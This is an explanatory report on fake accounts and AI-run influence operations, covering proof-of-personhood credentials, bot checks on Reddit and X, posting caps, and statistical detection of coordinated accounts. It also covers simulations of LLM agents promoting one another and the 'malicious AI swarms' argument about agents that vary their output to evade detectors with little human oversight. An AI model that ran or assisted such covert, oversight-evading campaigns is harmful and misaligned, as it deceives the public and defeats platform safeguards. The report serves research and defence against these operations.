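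The main threat is that people will rent out their credentials. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such systems keep their guarantees only if holders can't resell or share credentials and automated agents can't generate them. *Clear Human Web* (2026), which proposes its own scheme based on digital ID, cites research on a marketplace where AI agents pay people to do tasks, including credential fraud and bypassing authentication, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost about that much, 1,000 verified accounts would cost $25,000, compared with about $100 in phone codes. A government could easily afford that, but a small commercial spammer might not be able to.

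Adler and colleagues suggest giving credentials short expiry dates or requiring regular re-authentication, so that a borrowed credential stops working unless its owner keeps cooperating. The scheme in *Clear Human Web* limits each person to a fixed number of identities per site in each period, so anyone who rents one out has fewer left to use.

A verified person can also let an AI agent post from their account all day. The credential would still be valid, because it shows only that a person approved the account. Adler and colleagues accept this and argue that a single account does limited harm without others to amplify it. That seems right for astroturfing, which depends on having many accounts, but less so for a persona that has attracted a large audience.

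Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could also create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. This matters especially for influence operations, because a government that runs one might also control the office that certifies its citizens. A platform could refuse that government's credentials, but it would turn away everyone in the country who had no other issuer.

### Checks for suspected bots

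PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes four measures that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in March 2026 instead of verifying every user. Reddit would label permitted bots [App], keep removing harmful ones, and give users easier ways to report suspected bots. If Reddit suspected that an account was automated, it might require evidence that a person was behind it.

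Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts. It was already doing this before the announcement, so the figure is not evidence of whether the new measures work. It also doesn't show how many bots remain.

Reddit has labelled bots on their account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Bots built on Reddit's developer platform are labelled "Developer Platform App", and other bots that Reddit has registered or identified are labelled "App". A human moderator who uses a script for routine jobs might also get a label, so Reddit encourages people to keep automated and personal accounts separate.

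Reddit initially asked suspicious accounts to pass a passkey or Face ID check, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Somebody with fifty accounts could pass the check on all of them, but having to respond each time slows down an automated operation. Reddit was also considering World ID, which uses a biometric scan to give each person a single credential and so comes much closer to proving that accounts belong to different people. Huffman would accept government ID only where the law requires it. He said Reddit wanted to confirm that a person existed, not find out who they were, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

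Reddit's own checks concern who controls an account, and its rules still let a real person post text written by AI. Individual communities can set stricter standards.

X introduced a similar measure in October 2026. It may ask accounts flagged for unusual or automated-looking activity to pass a "liveness check" (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). Users submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and will soon be able to wave a hand at the camera instead (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI could imitate people in photos and live video, so camera checks may become less reliable as video generators improve.

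Selective checks spare most users but depend on the platform suspecting the right accounts. An automated account that posts three sensible comments a day may never trigger one. Honest users can also be flagged. One Reddit user said she lost her Instagram account after being wrongly flagged as a bot, even though she had submitted videos of herself, and that there was no human to appeal to. Reddit also treats other users' accusations as evidence of automation, so a hostile group could report someone with unpopular opinions to trigger a check. Huffman's announcement included no specific safeguard against this.

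### Digg's failed relaunch

Digg, a site where users vote on links, shows how quickly fake accounts can overwhelm a new platform. It opened a public test version in January 2026, and spammers arrived within hours because search engines still gave weight to links from its address. In its statement *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the company says it banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but could no longer trust the site's votes, comments and engagement.

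Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reports that Digg shut its site in March and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small core team. Digg blamed both bots and its failure to draw people away from established platforms, but it gave no estimate of how much of its activity was fake. It returned in May as a site that collects news about AI, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*.

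A new platform is at a disadvantage because all its accounts are recent, while an established one can be stricter with recent accounts and compare them with years of ordinary behaviour. Digg was also especially vulnerable because votes decided which links people saw, so a fake account could influence the site just by voting.

### X's paid checkmark and location display

X's blue checkmark once meant that the company had checked who was behind an account. For several years it has come with a paid subscription, and the German technology site heise writes in *X* that it now proves only that the user is willing to pay.

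On 5 December 2025 the European Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, fining X €120 million partly because it found the checkmark misleading. The decision followed a two-year investigation and rested on three breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission found that the checkmark left users more exposed to scams, including impersonation (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

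Charging for subscriptions makes fake accounts more expensive to run. At $3 a month, X's cheapest subscription would add $3,000 a month to the cost of running 1,000 accounts. But marking payment with a symbol that readers associate with verified identity does harm, because it lets an operator buy credibility for a persona.

X also shows where accounts are based, through a feature called "about this account" that it introduced in October 2025. This could expose a persona like Emily Hart, the supposed American Trump supporter whose creator lived in India. The Cambridge researchers recommend that other platforms add country labels, but note that many of the sellers they studied offer ways around them. An unexpected location is also weak evidence against an individual, who may be travelling or hiding from an abusive partner or government.

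Prices on the messaging apps suggest that showing an account's origin can still help. Verification codes for WhatsApp and Telegram averaged $1.02 and $0.89, nine or ten times the price for X. The researchers attribute part of the difference to stricter vetting, but the visible country code probably also raises prices by making operators compete for local numbers.

### Capping how much an account posts

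A rate limit caps how many times an account may post, reply, follow or send messages within a set period, called a window. If a limit of 50 posts resets at midnight, an account can publish 50 just before midnight and another 50 just after. A rolling window prevents this by always counting posts from the previous 24 hours. A second, hourly limit stops an account from using its whole daily allowance on one breaking story.

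Platforms can also set stricter limits for new accounts. Suppose an account may post five times a day in its first week and 50 times a day afterwards. If the platform catches an operator's accounts after three days, each will have made at most 15 posts instead of 150. Most ordinary new users won't notice the limit. Operators can store accounts until the accounts are old enough to post more, as somebody in Pakistan seems to have done with the 575,000 accounts that Meta acted against. But they have to pay for those accounts long before using them, and the platform has more time to find them.

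In theory, a platform could limit posts per person rather than per account. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* describes versions of the anonymous token system Privacy Pass that give each user a quota. An operator would then gain nothing by spreading posts over ten accounts, unless they could also obtain other people's tokens.

In May 2026, X cut the daily limit for accounts without a paid checkmark from 2,400 posts to 50 original posts and 200 replies, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. Social Media Today reported that X had left its other daily limits at 500 private messages and 400 follows, so the change does little to restrict accounts that exist to inflate someone's follower count.

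X says on its help page that posting limits reduce the load on its servers, though both outlets linked the cut to X's campaign against spam. AI-generated spam was still a problem in July, when X spent 24 hours posting live updates about its fight against it (Montti, 2026, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*). There might have been even more spam without the cap, so this doesn't prove that the cap failed.

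### What the cap costs an operator

An operation that publishes 250,000 items a day would have needed 105 accounts under the old limit of 2,400 items per account. An unverified account can now publish at most 250 items a day across its two allowances, so the operation would now need 1,000 accounts. At $0.10 a code, the 895 extra accounts would cost about $90.

This assumes four replies for every original post. An operator who wanted only original posts would need 5,000 accounts and would pay about $490 more than before.

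Phone codes are only part of the bill. Somebody also has to pay for internet connections, devices or software that imitates them, believable profiles and the computing power to run an AI model. Many of these costs rise with the number of accounts. When the platform suspends an account, the operator has to pay again for a replacement. A better measure is therefore

cost per post = account cost ÷ posts made before suspension

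where the account cost includes everything spent on creating and running the account. Faster suspension can matter as much as a more expensive sign-up:

| Account cost | Suspended after 20 posts | Suspended after 250 posts | Suspended after 7,500 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.5 cents | 0.04 cents | 0.001 cents |
| $2 | 10 cents | 0.8 cents | 0.03 cents |
| $25 | $1.25 | 10 cents | 0.3 cents |

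An unverified account on X that posted at the current limit would make 7,500 posts in 30 days. If the account cost $2 and the platform caught it after 20 posts, each post would cost 375 times as much as if the account had lasted the full 30 days.

The formula also shows when a cap might fail. Suppose each account costs *c* and posts *r* times a day, and the platform suspends a share *h* of the accounts each day. An account then lasts 1/*h* days on average, so

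cost per post = *ch* / *r*

Cutting an account's daily posts (*r*) from 2,400 to 250 multiplies the cost per post by 9.6 if the daily risk of suspension (*h*) stays the same. But accounts that post less may attract less suspicion. If *h* also fell to about a tenth, each post would cost roughly what it did before. To post as much, the operator would still have to run nearly ten times as many accounts at once, which gives investigators more chances to find links between them.

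Operators can also pay to avoid the cap. Engadget found that X's help page mentioned the old limit of 2,400 a day, which suggests that it still applies to subscribers. If the $3 subscription qualified, 105 paying accounts could publish 250,000 items a day for $315 a month. Heise notes that this plan, the cheapest, has no checkmark, so X may treat its subscribers as unverified. Even a more expensive plan would cost a state-backed operation very little, although payment records might help to identify it.

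Much astroturfing stays far below the posting limit. Forty angry comments under a news story take only one post from each of forty accounts, and the phone codes for those accounts cost about $4. A thousand accounts that each reply three times a day can fill many such discussions while using less than 2% of their allowance. A cap on posts therefore defends mainly against spam, and the platform has to make each additional fake account more expensive to defend against false majorities.

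Sign-up checks do not help when an operator rents or steals an established account, because its owner has already passed them. The account may also be old enough to escape the limits on new accounts. A platform can ask for verification again when the account's behaviour suddenly changes, but this works better against theft than rental, since a paid owner can pass the check again.

### What honest users pay

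X's cap probably affects few people directly. Social Media Today notes that 80% of X's users never post, and very few would want to reply more than 200 times in a day. But Heise found several people who had reached the limit of 50 posts. Someone posting live updates on a trial or a flood could easily reach it too, and might have to pay or stop in the middle of the event.

A fee of three dollars a month is trivial for a hired propaganda firm but significant for a student in a poor country. ID checks completely exclude people who have no ID. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential.

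A hostile government can refuse to issue a credential to a dissident, even if the credential is designed well enough to hide the dissident's name from a platform. *Clear Human Web* acknowledges that its scheme would let a state revoke a person's digital ID and so cut off their supply of new tokens. Dissidents may also stay silent because they don't trust the promise of anonymity. Some checks affect even people who never post. Reddit plans to make visitors log in to read, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026).

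Adler and colleagues suggest that exclusion is less likely if services keep credentials optional and use them only for extra features. A platform could let anyone post a few times a day without a credential and give verified people a higher limit or more reach. Unverified people could still speak, though other users might dismiss them as bots. Generous limits for unverified accounts would still allow manipulation through cheap fake accounts, while very strict ones would make the credential effectively mandatory.

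## Finding accounts that act together

Suppose an operator runs a hundred accounts posing as citizens, and each has its own writing style, passes a sign-up check and stays well below the posting limit. A moderator who examines any one of them may find nothing wrong. But to create a false majority, the accounts have to push the same opinion, candidate or post, so the best evidence is often what they have in common. Investigators therefore look for coordination more than for generated text, since proving that a model wrote a post doesn't connect the account to any other.

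Coordination detection relies on the assumption, stated in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), that genuine users act independently, so their behaviour should overlap only a little. This often fails for people who share a cause or a favourite singer, and they are the main source of errors.

### The standard procedure

Most methods resemble the one in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). An investigator works through six steps:

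1. Choose a trace, meaning the kind of behaviour to compare. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five: reposting the same posts, sharing the same web links, using the same hashtags, reposting one account's posts very quickly, and writing similar text. A platform can add sign-up times, devices and internet connections, which outsiders cannot see.

2. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a web link. Each cell records how often the account used the item.

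3. Give rare items more weight, because two accounts that share an obscure article have more in common than two that share the day's biggest story. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item.

4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of accounts. It runs from 0, for accounts with nothing in common, to 1, for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

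5. Keep only the pairs that are more similar than chance would predict.

6. Group the remaining pairs into clusters and give these to human reviewers.

The cosine similarity of two accounts is

*s* = Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼbⱼ* / (√(Σ*ⱼ* *aⱼ*²) × √(Σ*ⱼ* *bⱼ*²))

where *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* are the two accounts' weighted counts for item *j*. Suppose each account has shared ten links once, eight of the links are the same, and every link has a weight of 1. The top line adds up to 8. Each square root is √10, so the bottom line is 10 and the similarity is 0.8.

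Weighting can change that score a great deal. In a table of 1,000 accounts, for example, 500 might have shared each of the eight links that the two accounts have in common, while only ten shared each of the others. The weights are then about 1.1 and 4.6, and the similarity falls to 0.18. If the eight links in common are the rare ones instead, the similarity rises to 0.99.

Two busy accounts can have a high similarity score by chance because they both use many popular items. To estimate how much similarity chance would produce, Silva and colleagues use a model that shuffles items among accounts while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. For each combination of activity levels, they draw 100,000 random similarities and count how many are at least as high as the observed similarity.

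Hashtags from a Cuban operation illustrate the result. Under the chance model, the typical similarity of two equally active accounts rose from about 0.2 when each had used ten hashtags to more than 0.9 when each had used 500. Two real pairs each scored about 0.74, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both. But chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

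Even unlikely coincidences turn up when enough pairs of accounts are compared. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a one-in-100,000 coincidence could occur around 500 times. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this. They use their scores to rank accounts by suspicion, and a score is not the probability that an account is innocent.

Other researchers filter more simply. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, for example, keeps only the 0.5% of connections that link the most similar accounts. This is easy to apply, but it keeps 0.5% even if nobody is coordinating. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) first removes weak connections and then removes accounts that resemble few others, to reduce false positives. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) scores each user by how strict the filter must become before it cuts that user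 off from the network, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer.

### Results on known operations

Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine influence operations that a platform had already identified, together with ordinary accounts that posted about related topics on similar dates. They combined the evidence from reposts, hashtags and web links. The best version had an average AUC of about 0.75, but the results varied widely. These are six of the nine:

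| Operation | Accounts in the operation | Active enough to test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 578 | 475 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 503 | 428 | 0.97 |
| UAE | 3,658 | 2,822 | 0.88 |
| China 1 | 699 | 124 | 0.67 |
| Iran 4 | 2,519 | 227 | 0.63 |
| Iran 6 | 209 | 148 | 0.34 |

The method did worse than random guessing on the Iran 6 operation. About two times in three, it would rank a randomly chosen ordinary account as more suspicious than one from the operation.

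The AUC also leaves out accounts with little activity. To be included, an account needed at least ten relevant posts and ten sufficiently common items for at least one trace. Only about half the accounts in the nine operations met those requirements. Forty accounts that each leave one angry comment under a news story would not qualify for the test. A platform can connect such accounts through sign-up and login records, which the researchers did not have.

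A large operation can also distort the estimate of how likely accounts are to share the same item by chance. Silva and colleagues measure an item's popularity from data that may include the operation's own accounts, so a link that thousands of fake accounts share may look like an ordinary popular link.

### What changes when a model writes the posts

Copied wording can reveal that accounts are acting together, but AI generation weakens this clue more than any other because a model can phrase every post differently. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the best recent test of this. The researchers collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then used an open-weight Qwen model to write fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, which they added to the dataset without posting anything to Telegram. Because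 they had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each one. Every fake channel had ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted the campaign's story.

The table gives each detector's AUC on campaigns that left the trace it looks for and on campaigns where that trace was missing or weaker:

| What the detector compares | Trace present | Trace missing or weaker |
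|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied a post | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded it |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they posted over six hours |
| Shared web links | 1.00 with a common link | No better than guessing without one |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and a vaguer story |

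The meaning detector uses a model that treats English and Russian alike to convert each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It therefore caught campaigns that mixed the two languages as easily as campaigns in one language. A defender who looks only for copied text would miss campaigns that this method finds easily.

The detector was much less useful against the quiet campaigns than its AUC scores on them suggest. An analyst checking the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found, on average, one from the campaign whose channels reworded a common post, and usually none from the campaign whose channels each used their own voice. The rest were real channels that resembled one another even more than the campaign channels did.

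To catch 80% of the second campaign's channels, the detector would also have flagged 16.6% of the real ones. It would have wrongly flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, with only eight Israeli channels, but the pattern makes sense because channels that relay the same news agencies or state media produce many similar posts. By contrast, the detector that compared wording wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war.

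Coordinated accounts still need a common target when AI writes their posts. In a simulation led by researchers from the University of Naples Federico II and the University of Southern California, AI agents could be identified by their repeated promotion of one another. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) placed 50 agents on an imitation of X. Ten were assigned to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

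The researchers tested the ten campaign agents at three levels of organisation and ran each version three times. At the first level, the agents knew only their goal. At the second, they also knew who their teammates were. At the third, they proposed tactics every five rounds, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a joint plan.

| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint plan | Ordinary agents |
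|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that promoted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in the meaning of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were promoted one another about as much as agents with a joint plan. One agent said it reposted a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. Even agents that knew only the goal were about two and a half times as similar in their reposts as ordinary agents, so a shared goal can produce a visible pattern without detailed commands.

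It is less clear how spontaneous this was. According to the paper's main text, the agents had no coordination guidelines, but according to its appendix, the prompt for the second level added explicit instructions to coordinate. The agents had to spread a hashtag but did not have to avoid notice. They made up a fifth of a tiny network that ran on a single model, Llama 3.3. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but did not test whether a platform's detector would catch the agents.

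Sign-up records are another trace that remains even when a model writes the posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 22,020 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 31% belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name. One group had 167 members called "coalition_node". A shared name is only a clue. For example, 125 agents had names based on "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently. Operators on Moltbook also had no reason to hide that their accounts were AI, so careful operators on other platforms would probably leave fewer such patterns.

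Shared internet addresses, devices and login times can connect accounts even if their posts have nothing in common. An operator can change these too, but giving every account its own device and connection costs far more than rewording a post.

Comparing the meaning of posts may also become harder as more ordinary users write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which 100 agents, all running on the same Qwen model, imitated real channels. When they added campaigns, the detector that compares meaning had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61, because the simulated channels already resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did. The effect on a live platform should be smaller, since real users write with many different models and have their own interests.

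In the same simulation, some channels outside the campaign repeated its story in their own posts, and the detector wrongly flagged several of them. Similarity alone cannot distinguish a campaign from the people it has persuaded, so the researchers suggest also looking at account history and at who influenced whom.

### Movements and fan groups that look coordinated

Fans who promote a new single at midnight will share the same links and hashtags within minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtag cascades can align people's behaviour through emotion or shared identity, without any strategy.

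*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate matters. According to the paper, researchers have had good results in finding coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic.

*The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes an extremely coordinated group that turned out to be genuine protesters. A method that treated coordination as proof of manipulation would have flagged them. Another group had the second-lowest coordination in the data, but its more coordinated members also spread more propaganda. The researchers saw this as evidence of malicious intent. That conclusion seems too strong, because sincere partisans also use propaganda techniques.

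News events cause similar mistakes. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) looked at the ten days on which a classifier most often mistook legitimate communities for state-backed operations. On three of those days, a community was reacting to a particular event.

A suitable comparison group can prevent some of these errors. If a cluster of accounts posts about a flood, an investigator should compare those accounts with others that posted about the flood that day, not with users in general. Silva and colleagues' chance model adjusts for activity and popularity but not for topic, community or timing, so people who share an interest may still look suspicious.

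Investigators can also require several actions to match, such as the same link posted with the same hashtags in the same order. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) notes that such combinations are less likely to happen by chance, but that investigators who require them can miss looser coordination.

After that, a reviewer has to find out whether the accounts are hiding their connection. The same pattern can have an innocent or a deceptive explanation:

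| Pattern | Possible innocent explanation | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts post the same text | A charity or union published a template | Whether the template is public and names its source |
| Accounts post within minutes of each other | They follow the same news alert or joined an open call to action | Whether other followers of the same source behaved similarly |
| Accounts joined on the same day | People moved together from another site | Names, devices and activity since sign-up |
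| Accounts use the same internet connection | They belong to one newsroom, university or household | Whether the accounts claim to be strangers in different places |

Twenty accounts that pose as mothers in different states but log in from one device are much stronger evidence of coordination than twenty accounts that post the same slogan. If the records are inconclusive, the platform can ask the users to show that separate people control the accounts. Reviewers also need to know the language and local politics, or they may mistake a common saying or protest chant for a script.

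### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI agents could overcome much of the detection described so far. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

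They argue that human labour limited earlier influence operations. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff could test only so many messages and maintain only so many personas. A swarm could run continuously, learn which messages work in each community and maintain thousands of personas, which would make a false consensus more convincing. Existing methods look for accounts that are suspiciously similar, so a swarm whose members differ in style and timing could evade them.

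Part of this argument has experimental support. In the *TeleTwin* tests, varied wording and timing defeated the simplest detectors, but a campaign could still be detected by the meaning of its posts. The larger claim, that swarms could shift public opinion where human operations failed, is a projection. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond.

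It is also unclear how many existing operations would count as swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree to which a campaign has each property of a swarm, because many campaigns will combine agents with human direction. The paper also recommends testing detectors separately in each language and dialect, with help from local speakers.

Schroeder and colleagues do not expect any defence to stop every swarm. They want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered. Their main proposals are at very different stages:

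| Proposal | Evidence so far | Still to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous detection of unlikely coordination, with public audits | Tests on past operations and synthetic campaigns | Error rates on live traffic, and whether audits catch misuse |
| Simulated swarms that help developers improve detectors | Several small simulations | Whether the results hold on real platforms |
| Verification that protects privacy | Working cryptographic methods and some account checks | Whether it reduces manipulation on a large platform without excluding many people |
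| An "AI Influence Observatory" shared by universities, civil society and international bodies | Earlier data-sharing between platforms and researchers | The observatory itself |
| Optional "AI shields" that label or hide likely swarm posts | None in the *Science* article | Accuracy, and resistance to false reports |

Continuous detection would scan posts as they appear and look for statistically unlikely coordination, without judging whether the posts are true. Its errors could silence people quickly. At a false positive rate of 1%, a system that monitored ten million genuine accounts would flag 100,000 of them. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots activity also comes in bursts and that attackers could learn to imitate it. They want mandates, audits and transparency to prevent misuse, but warn that a badly designed mandate could be used to target particular platforms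 for political reasons.

Simulation can help test a detector before anyone uses it on real people, but the simulated users must differ from one another as real users do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulated Telegram fell far short of this condition. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates a whole campaign in ten phases, from early research to amplification and evaluation, but leaves comparison with real operations for later work.

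For verification, Schroeder and colleagues favour passkeys, cryptographic proofs and "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, with repeated checks to limit hijacking. They concede that proof of humanity is not a complete solution.

The observatory would collect evidence in a common format, give approved researchers access to data and publish verified reports on serious incidents, which regulators could then act on. Its value would depend on platforms handing over enough data, and X's recent announcements show that outsiders may get little.

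### What X disclosed in 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres and energy. According to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, X described the themes of their posts and published screenshots, but gave no details about the operators, the evidence for a link to China, the audience or what the other accounts were doing. X also left unclear how many accounts it had suspended.

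*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, reconstructed part of the activity. He noticed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

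Linvill concluded that no real people had seen the posts. His search may have missed accounts that didn't use the hashtag, so it doesn't establish the reach of all 200, and it provides no evidence about the other 199,800. It does suggest that X had largely stopped the activity in January, months before announcing it in August. Without the archive, outsiders could easily have assumed that 200,000 accounts had recently been attacking data centres.

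In a second announcement on 14 October, three weeks before the US midterm elections, X said it had suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to operations involving Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). X said the accounts had targeted politicians "across the political spectrum" and that it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations". It did not say how many it linked to each country.

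This total doesn't show how well X finds influence operations, since nobody outside the company knows how many it missed or how many of the 13,000 were mistakes. X suspends far more accounts for other reasons. It told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million in 2024 for platform manipulation and spam, according to *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026).

Google publishes somewhat more. Its *TAG Bulletin* for late 2025 lists how many YouTube channels Google removed in each network, their language and subject, and the country Google linked them to. Google removed 3,715 channels in one network it linked to China. Readers still cannot check the evidence behind Google's conclusions.

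Twitter used to share more with outside researchers. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave them the posts of six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. The data contained 705,864 tweets, 84% of which had no likes, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*. The researchers could judge the networks' behaviour and reach for themselves, but they did not see Twitter's internal technical evidence.

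DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that that evidence includes internet addresses, login patterns and device information. It may show that someone ran a network from China without showing who they were or whether the government directed them. Outside researchers can sometimes help answer those questions because they can follow an operation across several platforms. DiResta helped lead this work at Stanford, so she has an interest in defending it, but Linvill's search supports the case for sharing data.

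Outsiders can also find accounts that are still active. Two weeks after X's October announcement, Graphika reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, were posing as American voters on X. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes one that seemed to have replaced a removed account and had attacked Democratic leaders during the October 2025 government shutdown. Another had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked or bought it. X's login records might show which, and whether X had missed these accounts in its October sweep or had examined and cleared them.

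## Removing, demoting, correcting and cutting off access to models

Once a platform suspects a network, it can remove the whole network, suspend individual accounts, show their posts to fewer people, stop paying them or add context to what they post. The right choice depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | Speed | Can the platform undo it? | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
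|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a network | Instant, after an investigation that may take weeks | Partly; a movement silenced before a vote cannot get that time back | Proof that the accounts share an operator or hide their connection | Many people lose their voice at once |
| Suspend one account | Instant, after a review | Mostly, if the platform keeps the account's data | Proof of a false identity, hidden automation or another breach | One person loses their posts and contacts |
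| Reduce reach | Minutes | Yes, but the lost readers don't come back | Strong suspicion, if the measure is temporary | An honest user loses readers, perhaps without knowing |
| Withdraw payment | By the next payment date | Yes, by paying late | A breach of the payment rules | Someone may lose their living |
| Add context | Usually hours | Yes | A claim that somebody can check, and a source | Readers distrust an accurate post |

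Withdrawing payment works mainly against people who post for money, such as the student behind Emily Hart.

When a platform suspends accounts one at a time, the operator can replace each one as it is removed. A platform that maps the network first can remove all the accounts at once, but their posts keep circulating in the meantime. Temporarily reducing the reach of those posts can limit how many people see them before the accounts are removed.

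Moderators who have to prioritize should start with the accounts that have large audiences. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* traces six posts on X to a single ChatGPT prompt by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. The most-viewed post, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

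### Notice and appeal

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform must give users reasons when it removes or demotes their posts, stops their payments or suspends their accounts. All but the smallest platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and they cannot leave the handling of a complaint entirely to software.

Appeals matter partly because influence operators use platforms' enforcement systems against their critics. The February report also describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents. In these reports, the operators claimed to have abused the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that they sent the complaints, but X had restricted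 Hui's account by late November 2025, and searches for his name brought up impostors instead.

The same user suggested that operators had backed some false complaints with AI-generated screenshots. Moderators should therefore never treat the number of complaints as evidence, and should check the original post rather than a screenshot of it.

A notice should name the rule, list the posts or accounts concerned and explain how to appeal. In a network case, the platform can reasonably withhold the exact technical traces, since they would help the operator build a better network. Withholding them makes it harder for an innocent user to answer the accusation, so a reviewer who took no part in the first decision should see the full evidence.

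### How quickly removed networks return

The best-documented case is the Chinese operation Spamouflage. In August 2023, Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In May 2024, OpenAI linked it to a website that published dissidents' personal information, and the status reports on "cyber special operations" later described what appears to be the same site. Graphika was still finding Spamouflage accounts on X in October 2026.

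Those reports also show what happened after one round of removals. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. In it, the user claimed that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

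In November OpenAI found accounts posting the same memes under a new version of the campaign's hashtag, in more natural Japanese. One X account had attacked the dissident Li Ying in January, gone quiet for ten months and then joined the campaign against Takaichi. If the operator's count is right, the removals did not stop the campaign for as long as a month.

The removals may still have helped to keep the campaign small. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. An operator can replace an account in minutes but has to rebuild its following. However, OpenAI could see only the posts that the platforms had left up, so the removed ones may have drawn more views.

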